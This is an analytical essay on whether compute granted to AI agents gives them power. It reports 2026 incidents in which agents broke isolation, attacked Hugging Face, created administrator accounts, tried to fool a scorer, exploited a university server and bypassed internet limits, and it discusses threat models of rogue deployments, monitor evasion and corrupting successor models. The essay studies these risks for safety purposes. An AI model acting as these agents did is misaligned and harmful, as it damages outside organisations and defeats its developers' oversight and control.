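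Either amount is small compared with an authorised budget. The hypothetical grant of 1% of OpenAI's experimental compute in 2026 would provide about 8,300 H100s for the whole year, several hundred times as many as one copy would need. An agent in March 2026 could therefore expect to get far more compute by doing good work and receiving a large grant than by taking it in secret. This supports the part of the accumulation threat model in which a scheming AI earns its resources.

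It also means METR's "small" doesn't apply to agents with large budgets of their own. If an agent can take roughly what its user can access, the limit depends on the user, and a typical researcher has a modest share of a company's chips. An agent that divided compute among forty projects would have access to the compute of all forty. It could use the chips openly and would only have to hide what it was using them for.

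### Limits of the pilot

METR discloses that any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another developer took part and withdrew, perhaps because the results were bad.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. A company might redact how many GPUs a typical researcher can use, for example, without changing METR's conclusions, but that number would matter a lot to anyone trying to estimate the size of a rogue deployment.

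METR depends on good relations with these companies and acknowledges that this influenced its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies couldn't veto the public report, though. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response. Rein's exercise took place only at Anthropic, where a staff member had proposed it separately from the pilot, so METR had no equivalent test of the other three companies' safeguards.

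METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, but no second Frontier Risk Report seems to have appeared by late November. METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's own August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the subject closest to rogue deployments, but the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and it redacted nothing.

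Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review suggests that the situation had changed since March, though a review of one company's report cannot replace a new assessment of all four companies.

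Other signs also suggest that METR's findings on means are out of date. In May, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported this improvement and added that the capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If agents have also improved at strategy and stealth, their main weaknesses in the pilot, the conclusion about robustness may no longer hold.

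### A calculation on a university's server

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in the server's software, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools.

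Of the incidents reported in ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), only one directly involved someone else's compute. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis and tried to use a tool on a university's public website, but the tool returned an error. The model looked for another way, found a flaw in the website's software and ran its calculation on the university's server.

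By putting the tool online for public use, the university had already offered strangers a little computing, but not the ability to run their own commands. The incident is closer to a visitor walking into the machine room after finding the help desk closed than to a contractor mining cryptocurrency for a month. Still, the model worked around an error message when it could have reported that the tool was broken.

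Anthropic judged that the known cases in these four categories had minimal real-world impact. It considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported over the summer, including three in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, as described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement because Anthropic withheld the affected organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request.

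Anthropic began its review in July with records of cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run without internet access. It later expanded the review to cover reinforcement learning with internet access, the company's internal use of Claude, and tests that involved searching real websites. Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, so it can find rare behaviour. A single case from so many runs suggests that taking over a stranger's server is uncommon, but Anthropic's agents do so much work that uncommon behaviour will still occur.

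Press accounts differ on how far Anthropic went in response. ITmedia reports that Anthropic decided to cut off internet access in all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary reports only that the company restricted some types of internet access while testing models during training. Either measure would protect other people's servers but would not affect what an agent does with Anthropic's own chips.

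### What the agents wanted the compute for

OpenAI's agents did something much larger when they attacked Hugging Face in July, which led the company to withdraw compute from them. The other known cases look like this:

| Agent | Compute it used | Amount | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, or an early version of it | Its developers' GPUs | Not published | Nothing that helped with its task |
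| Anthropic's agents in the study of ten failures | Their own grant, spent on rerunning unchanged methods | About 13 chip-hours | A luckier score |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A free AI model on the internet | Not published, probably tiny | Finishing its task |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A university's server | Not published, apparently one calculation | Finishing its task |

The 13 chip-hours come from 26 reruns of about half an hour each and would have cost about $36 at $2.74 per chip-hour. In every case except ROME's, the agent was trying to do its assigned task or to look as though it had done it. None of these agents is known to have saved compute or money for later.

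This is good evidence that agents will use compute they weren't given when it helps them finish a task, but poor evidence that they want compute for its own sake or for some hidden goal. The distinction matters less than it might seem for a company deciding how large a budget to grant, because research alone can give an agent a reason to keep using more compute. Extra compute stops helping with most programming tasks once the code passes its tests. In research, another experiment might always improve the result, and an agent on a year-long project has a use for more chips every month.

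An agent that cared only about its assigned research could therefore keep taking compute from other projects, and the people running the cluster might mistake it for a scheming AI that was starting to accumulate power. To tell the difference, they would have to find out what the agent was doing with the chips. The records in the Anthropic cases were good enough to show this, but nobody has published where the coins went in ROME's case.

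## OpenAI's withdrawal of compute from its agents in July and August 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents used some of the compute OpenAI had given them for a cybersecurity evaluation to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then withdrew compute from several of its models, and it has published some figures on where that compute went.

### What the agents did with their grant

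The evaluation, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to find out the most its models could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

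OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the agents that broke out had a task made impossible by an unnoticed flaw in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents' activity on an internal service they all used, and turned it into a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task within about four hours (Greenblatt, 2026). They didn't use this method because they thought the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

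According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and never intended to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

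One agent's larger budget may have mattered a lot. The agent that started the message board passed its work to another agent, which had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so the agents were partly pooling their budgets.

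Nobody has published how much compute the attack used. At the $4 per agent-hour from Anthropic's study of ten failures, 700 agents running for two days would use about $134,000 of inference, less than a thousandth of a $200 million grant. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, but it would still be a tiny share of a frontier developer's research budget.

Investigating the attack probably took more compute than the attack itself. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's own investigation used $4 million to $15 million of compute.

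The agents also gained the use of other people's computers, but mostly to get information. Greenblatt lists access to shared infrastructure among their less common reasons for joining the attack. They were trying to pass a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 was when it looked for a free AI model. They did far more harm than it did, though, so a narrow motive is not much protection when hundreds of capable agents share it.

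Most of what is known about the withdrawal of compute comes from OpenAI, because the agreed scope of the independent investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI also chose the period the investigators studied and could redact non-public information. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say those agents were often unreliable.

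### The warnings before 20 July

On 12 May, during training, agents at OpenAI started leaving each other notes. Later that month, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic brought down the internal service. Responders then found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. After two days of repairs, OpenAI let its cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July.

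OpenAI interrupted the agents' work, then let it resume before understanding the problem. The leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet understand why the message board mattered. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

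Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about a different evaluation run. Its staff found that the agents' files contained credentials Hugging Face had already cancelled and replaced.

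By then the attack had been over for a week. Activity dropped after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended together. If the agents had reached a time limit, that ordinary limit on their compute did more to stop them than OpenAI's monitoring did.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI hadn't been watching these agents as closely as others. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on internal use of its best models and on the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have caught the attack.

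OpenAI had also caught an earlier problem, which it described in a July post. A model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company suspended access to the model and improved its safeguards. OpenAI can therefore withdraw compute before any known harm to outsiders, at least when few people are using a model and someone is monitoring it closely.

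### Taking the compute back

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it acted within a day. The main steps were these:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the container service used for training, and later restored it with restrictions |
| 23 July | Reported all known workloads of the internal model's family shut down |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference of the internal model and its derivatives |
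| Late July to early August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Restricted Astra to more secure research environments |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run |

The container service supplies the sandboxes where models run code. Without it, a model can still produce text but can't do much of the work that reinforcement learning rewards. OpenAI also paused its best models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

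On 29 July, six days after reporting that everything was shut down, OpenAI staff found that they had missed one copy from the internal model's family, which was still receiving a little traffic. Nothing suggests that the copy was hiding. Large research organisations can lose track of which copies are running, and this prevents them from withdrawing compute from all of them.

The agents might also have been able to interfere with the withdrawal. On 19 July, some of them gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI's account of the response doesn't mention any resistance from the agents. But these agents were trying to pass a test, and an AI trying to keep its compute could have done much more harm with such accounts. The ease of this withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about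 how a developer would fare against agents trying to prevent one.

The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release, while smaller-scale work, other research and customer products continued. The largest run stayed on hold beyond the two weeks, until 28 August. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

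Agents that got their compute back also take more compute to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

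The restrictions of 7 August were instead a response to preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, which would put it in the "Critical" category of the company's safety rules. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, and safety research moved first.

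### Where Astra's compute went

In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI showed that in the week after 7 August, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of GPUs, but these percentages are enough to work out the proportions. Suppose Astra-class models started with 100 units of compute. They lost 59.2 units, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50.3 units. Since 50.3 units was a 17.2% increase for the other models, they must have started with

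$$\frac{0.85 \times 59.2}{0.172} \approx 293$$

Other models had therefore held about 2.9 times as much compute as Astra-class models. The rest follows by addition:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −2.3% |

Astra's share of the total fell from about 25% to about 11%, but the total barely changed. This result doesn't depend much on the exact value of the "about 85%" offset. If the offset was between 80% and 90%, other models had started with 2.8 to 3.1 times Astra's allocation, and the total fell by 1.4% to 3.2%.

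OpenAI takes the figures as a sign that researchers moved compute from Astra to other models, and says that researchers' own accounts support this. This is probably right, but some of the rise in other models' compute that week might have happened even without new limits on Astra, because reinforcement learning had dropped sharply after 20 July and teams were still moving their work into the restored environment. Weekly figures over a longer period for each class of model would help to separate the two effects.

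Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments went to runs that tested the new security measures, so the 25% may be far from Astra's normal share. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, and they exclude pretraining and the agents that researchers use for coding.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* interprets the figures less favorably than OpenAI does, as showing how little a safety restriction achieves even in a company that wants it to work. That is a bit harsh, because the restriction was supposed to keep Astra out of insecure environments, and it cut Astra's compute by more than half in a week. But it did very little to slow down AI development in general.

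Total compute fell in July because OpenAI shut down a service that nearly all of its reinforcement learning depended on, so researchers couldn't simply switch to another model. The August restrictions had a different effect because they limited one class of model and left the others available. A developer that distrusts one model can probably take away its compute without losing much, because the chips remain useful. If it distrusts all its agents, it has to leave chips idle or give them to people, and the pressure to restore the agents' access will be much stronger.

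### The September pause

OpenAI had to stop again 23 days after restarting its largest run. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and asked another organisation's chatbot for help with a search task. The run continued for two and a half hours after a person began looking at it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the system should have stopped the run automatically, and its failure to do so left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves.

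OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all inference in which they used tools. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack had applied only to reinforcement learning on certain models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In its own report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September.

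OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run. It decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so most of its training may have stopped for only about six days. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had got out.

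Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them. Training resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed this flaw too, but the two organisations haven't verified the fix.

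OpenAI took more than a week in July to learn of an attack that hundreds of its agents had joined, but by September its detection had improved enough to notice a single agent's misbehaviour in 15 minutes. Its review of earlier activity was still turning up incidents, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Monitoring may also get harder. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the company can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, because newer models can manipulate it and can complete some complex tasks without writing any.

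## Whether compute inside an AI developer gives an AI power outside it

OpenAI had always controlled the compute it took back in July and August. An agent with a million dollars' worth of GPU time can only run programs on machines that someone else can switch off. It can't use that time to hire a lawyer or rent an office, as a person could with a million dollars. To gain power outside the developer, it would have to turn the compute into something useful elsewhere, such as money, stolen data or a successor model that customers rely on.

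An AI with compute inside a developer could try to gain power outside it by running extra copies of a model for its own ends, turning compute into money, steering research, or earning larger grants through useful work, but each of these takes more than compute.

### What 1% of a cluster is worth

Suppose a developer has 100,000 GPUs for research and its agents control 1% of them. At $2.50 an hour, which is near the autumn 2026 price of an H100, a year of those 1,000 GPUs is worth

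$$1000 \times 8760 \times 2.50 \approx 22 \text{ million dollars}$$

The developer would receive this full resale value only if it rented out the chips for every hour of the year at that price. If it used them for research at 25% utilisation, they would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little less than Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4o's final training run. That would also be enough to run the invented experiment on duplicate documents more than 9,000 times.

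Much of that research would find nothing, but one good result could pay for all of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of large language models by 1%. A discovery that saved OpenAI 1% of the $25 billion it may spend on research compute in 2026 would be worth $250 million, more than 11 times the cost of renting the GPUs.

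But the developer would get that $250 million, not the agents. An AI that wanted cash would have to sell the GPU time itself. If it recovered as little of the value as the NSF researcher and the CSIRO contractor did, it would get $1 million to $3 million.

### Running extra copies

The 2024 post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, introduced the idea of a rogue deployment. It distinguished internal rogue deployments, which run in the developer's own data centre, from external ones, which run elsewhere after someone, or the model itself, has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company.

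How much an internal deployment could do depends partly on its compute. At the $4 per agent-hour from Anthropic's study of ten failures, $22 million would keep about 625 agents running all year. That is nearly as many as attacked Hugging Face, and easily enough to harm another company.

The copies would also need a connection to the outside world, accounts or stolen passwords to use there, and a way to hide from the developer's monitors. Compute can help them get these. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes agents that use compute meant for experiments to study how to get past monitors, find unknown security flaws or copy themselves to new machines.

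A developer can make this harder by keeping a complete list of the models it is running and by limiting how much data leaves its data centres, since a frontier model's weights are a very large file. It knows where its chips are, so as a last resort it can shut down an internal deployment by switching off the data centre. An external deployment is much harder to shut down, but an AI that copies itself out of the company loses its compute budget. It then has to find money or other people's machines to run on, and its 1,000 GPUs would help it only through the work it had already done with them.

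### Turning compute into money

To sell GPU time, an AI would need customers, a way to connect them to the chips and an account to receive their payments. Mining cryptocurrency requires no customers, but it does require a connection to the outside, and a firewall first drew attention to ROME's mining. Developers can block this route fairly easily by cutting training jobs off from the internet, as OpenAI did when it restarted training in October.

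If an AI turned a year's use of 1,000 GPUs into $2 million, it could rent about 91 GPUs for a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour. It would be giving up more than nine tenths of its compute for chips that its developer can't switch off. An AI that expected to lose its grant soon might accept that exchange, but one that expected a larger grant next year probably wouldn't.

The agents' labour might sell for more than the chips. If 625 agents did programming work online for $10 an hour each, they would earn about $55 million in a year. But they would have to find almost 5.5 million hours of paid work and do it through accounts that usually require a name and bank details.

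An agent inside a developer may also know things it could sell without any compute budget, such as unpublished training methods. A company worried about an AI raising money should probably consider the AI's access to secrets before its access to chips.

### Steering research

An agent steers research when it influences which experiments people run, what they believe about the results, or what goes into the training of the next model. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an agent that pushes a company towards kinds of model that will be hard to monitor. Another agent might approve safety experiments that waste resources. Pistillo and colleagues also draw on a threat map by Apollo Research, in which a misaligned agent subverts research on misalignment or corrupts its successor's training data. It could also corrupt the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training.

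Changing a model can take almost no compute. Training on just 2,400 examples changed an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but the agent that wrote those examples had to test more than 50 solutions first. An agent that wanted a particular change in its successor would need a similar search, so an experiment budget would help it even if making the change itself took little compute.

The agent would also face the same alignment problem as its developers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies have no reliable method for training models to pursue the goals the companies intend. A misaligned agent has no such method either, unless it discovers one. Making a successor misaligned in some way is easier than giving it exactly the agent's own goals, and a successor with different goals may be no use to the agent. A misalignment cycle could therefore be very dangerous for people even if no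 single AI gained power from it.

An agent employed to do alignment research could use the developer's compute, with the developer's approval, to look for an accurate method of setting an AI's goals. It could then use that method to give a successor its own goals, and report a less accurate one to the company.

Developers can defend against this by having people, or models from a different family, repeat important experiments and inspect training data. Testing the finished successor is a weaker defence. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned.

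An AI that steers research can also gain influence outside the developer without hiding any GPUs, because the developer itself releases the AI's successor to customers. An AI that shaped its successor's character would have influence wherever people used that successor.

### Earning larger grants

In the accumulation threat model, an AI gains resources mainly by doing good research. If agents started with 1% of a cluster and doubled their share every three months, they would control 64% of it after 18 months. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads grew faster than this between February and August 2026, though leading work is not the same as controlling compute.

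The developer would probably replace the model several times in a year and a half. Anthropic, for example, published safety reports on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and on Opus 4.7 in April. If a company gives a budget to whichever model currently does a job, the next model inherits it. To benefit from the later grants, an AI would have to pass its aims on to its successors, which is the hardest part of steering research. Otherwise, it would have to act before it was replaced.

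A developer can't stop this by rewarding only good work, because a scheming AI and a trustworthy one would both do good work and ask for more chips. The developer could cap the agents' total share of compute regardless of their results. It could also make larger grants depend on evidence about the model's aims, but the Hacker-Opus result suggests such evidence is hard to get.

A larger compute grant doesn't by itself give an AI agent power outside the company, but it lets the agent run more copies of itself and gives it more GPU time it could sell and more influence over research. The value of that influence depends on whether the developer is short of chips or of people and agents who know what to do with them.

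### Whether chips or researchers limit progress

Economists and AI researchers have argued about this question mostly because of what it implies for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use roughly this definition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so the question interests senior people at the companies that are automating their research.

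In a *software* intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, without extra hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought labels a rough note, describes limited compute as one of the strongest objections to this idea. New algorithms have to be tested on chips, and beyond some point it may be impossible to go faster without more chips.

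Whitfill and Wu study this objection with a standard tool from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is the labour of people and AI researchers, and *γ* is the weight on compute. The elasticity *σ* measures how well one input can replace the other. When *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are *substitutes*. Enough skilled researchers can then make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments carefully and learning a lot from small ones. When *σ* is below 1, compute and labour are *complements*, and a shortage of one limits the effort however much there is of the other. In a bakery with one oven, for example, hiring more bakers soon stops producing more bread.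 When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, a case between the two.

The next table gives research effort as a multiple of today's, with *γ* set at one half for illustration.

| | Substitutes (σ = 2) | In between (σ = 1) | Complements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Same labour, 1% of the compute | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
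| 100 times the labour, 1% of the compute | 26 | 1 | 0.02 |

Effort then feeds into better algorithms:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *Ȧ* is how fast it improves, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and *λ* is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* grows with *A*.

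If labour and compute are complements, a fixed supply of chips caps *F*. An explosion then requires *φ* to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because, if it did, a constant human staff could have produced an explosion without any AI researchers. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion only requires *φ* + *λ* to exceed 1. Earlier research found this possible, though the evidence was mixed.

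### What the estimates show

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that compute and labor are strong substitutes, with *σ* at about 2.58.

But the best models also grew, so experiments near their size became more expensive even as each operation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

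Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The 2.58 estimate is also less secure than it looks, since it falls to 0.89 in a robustness check that calculates compute prices differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which indicates complements, although 1 is within the margin of error.

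Researchers also disagree. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown said he thought a frontier developer with all the most brilliant people in the world but "100x less compute" would probably make less progress than it does now. If compute and labour are complements, as in the table's right-hand column, he would be right however brilliant the people were. With *σ* at 2, he would be right only if they amounted to less than about 3.6 times the present labour, so his guess fits complements better. One of the NanoGPT record holders METR interviewed said ideas were his bottleneck. Both could be right, because a NanoGPT run takes minutes on eight GPUs, while Brown works on models for which a serious test takes far more compute.

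Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to choose a value of *σ*. They ask when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without growth in staff or compute, and derive this condition:

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here *r* is the return to research, *e* is how much research effort rises as models become more capable, and *c* is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. *r* is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. *c* is estimated at about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

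The current figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. They think the figure has been rising, so it could pass 15% soon. A shortage of experimental compute would lower it, because a better model adds little when its experiments have to wait for chips.

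OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This has been cited as a sign that developers still find extra labour valuable. OpenAI would probably not have moved so much compute to agents if it thought experiments were the only thing holding it back, although the share presumably started out tiny.

Other economists doubt that a shortage of compute would stop progress from accelerating. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. This holds even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) describes how AI could also improve chip technology and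 chip production, which would keep progress accelerating after gains from software alone had stalled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the experimental bottleneck out of its model.

Better data could resolve much of this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Developers could more easily ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

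### What this means for whoever allocates experiments

If compute and labour are complements, an agent that divides compute among projects has a lot of power. It largely decides which projects succeed, because every team needs chips and can't replace them with more agents. But diverting a small amount of compute would achieve little research. In the table, if a rogue group had as much labour as the whole company but only 1% of its experimental compute, its research effort would be 2% of the company's.

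If labour and compute were substitutes, the same group would manage 30%. Allocating experiments would then matter less, because a team that lost its chips could still make a lot of progress by thinking harder. But small quotas would be much more dangerous, and a developer that watched only large training jobs could miss a serious research programme. It would have to watch agent inference at least as closely, because inference supplies the labour.

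An agent could also get around the limits of complements by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant but acknowledge that AI might become better at it than people. Early evidence from Anthropic's two experiments is mixed, since only one produced methods that clearly carried over to larger models.

All of this applies to machine learning research. Finding a security flaw or persuading an employee may take no training runs, so a shortage of experimental compute would do little to protect against either.

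### A grant that the developer can take back

One objection to treating compute as power is that the developer grants an agent its quota for a purpose and can withdraw it at any time, whereas a bank balance belongs to the account holder.

A developer's ability to take back compute limits an agent's power, but the developer has to notice a problem first, which took OpenAI more than a week in July. If agents misused 1,000 GPUs for a week, the compute would cost $420,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and the developer couldn't take back anything the agents had already learned or stolen. Granting compute for a stated purpose also restrains an agent only if someone checks what its jobs actually do.

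A developer loses more by taking compute back as its agents do more of the work. If it stopped using 100,000 GPUs because it no longer trusted its agents, it would waste $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* considers most of a company's research automated when giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Past that point, a company could still withdraw the compute, but it would need very strong evidence that its agents were untrustworthy, and a careful AI would try to avoid producing such evidence.

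### Whether many agents are one holder

A grant of 1,000 GPUs might consist of 1,000 grants of one GPU each, to agents working on different problems for different people. Each GPU is worth about $22,000 a year, which gives nobody much power. Adding the grants together makes sense only if the agents can act together.

AI agents that share a model don't necessarily act as a single holder of compute. Two copies with the same dispositions may still want different things if each wants a high score on its own task. They would then compete for a spare GPU much as employees might. Even agents with a shared goal don't act as a single holder if they can't find each other or move resources.

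To test whether agents are independent or form a single holder of compute, a developer can check whether the others make up the loss when one agent loses its compute. If 1,000 agents are independent and the developer stops 100, it loses the work of those 100 and the rest carry on as before. If the agents form a single holder, the others take over the unfinished work, perhaps with budgets intended for something else. A developer could run this test deliberately by pausing a few agents at random.

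By this test, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were partly a single holder, because they took over each other's work and partly pooled their budgets. But only about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. If the same proportion of agents holding a $22 million grant joined such a group, the group would control about $13 million.

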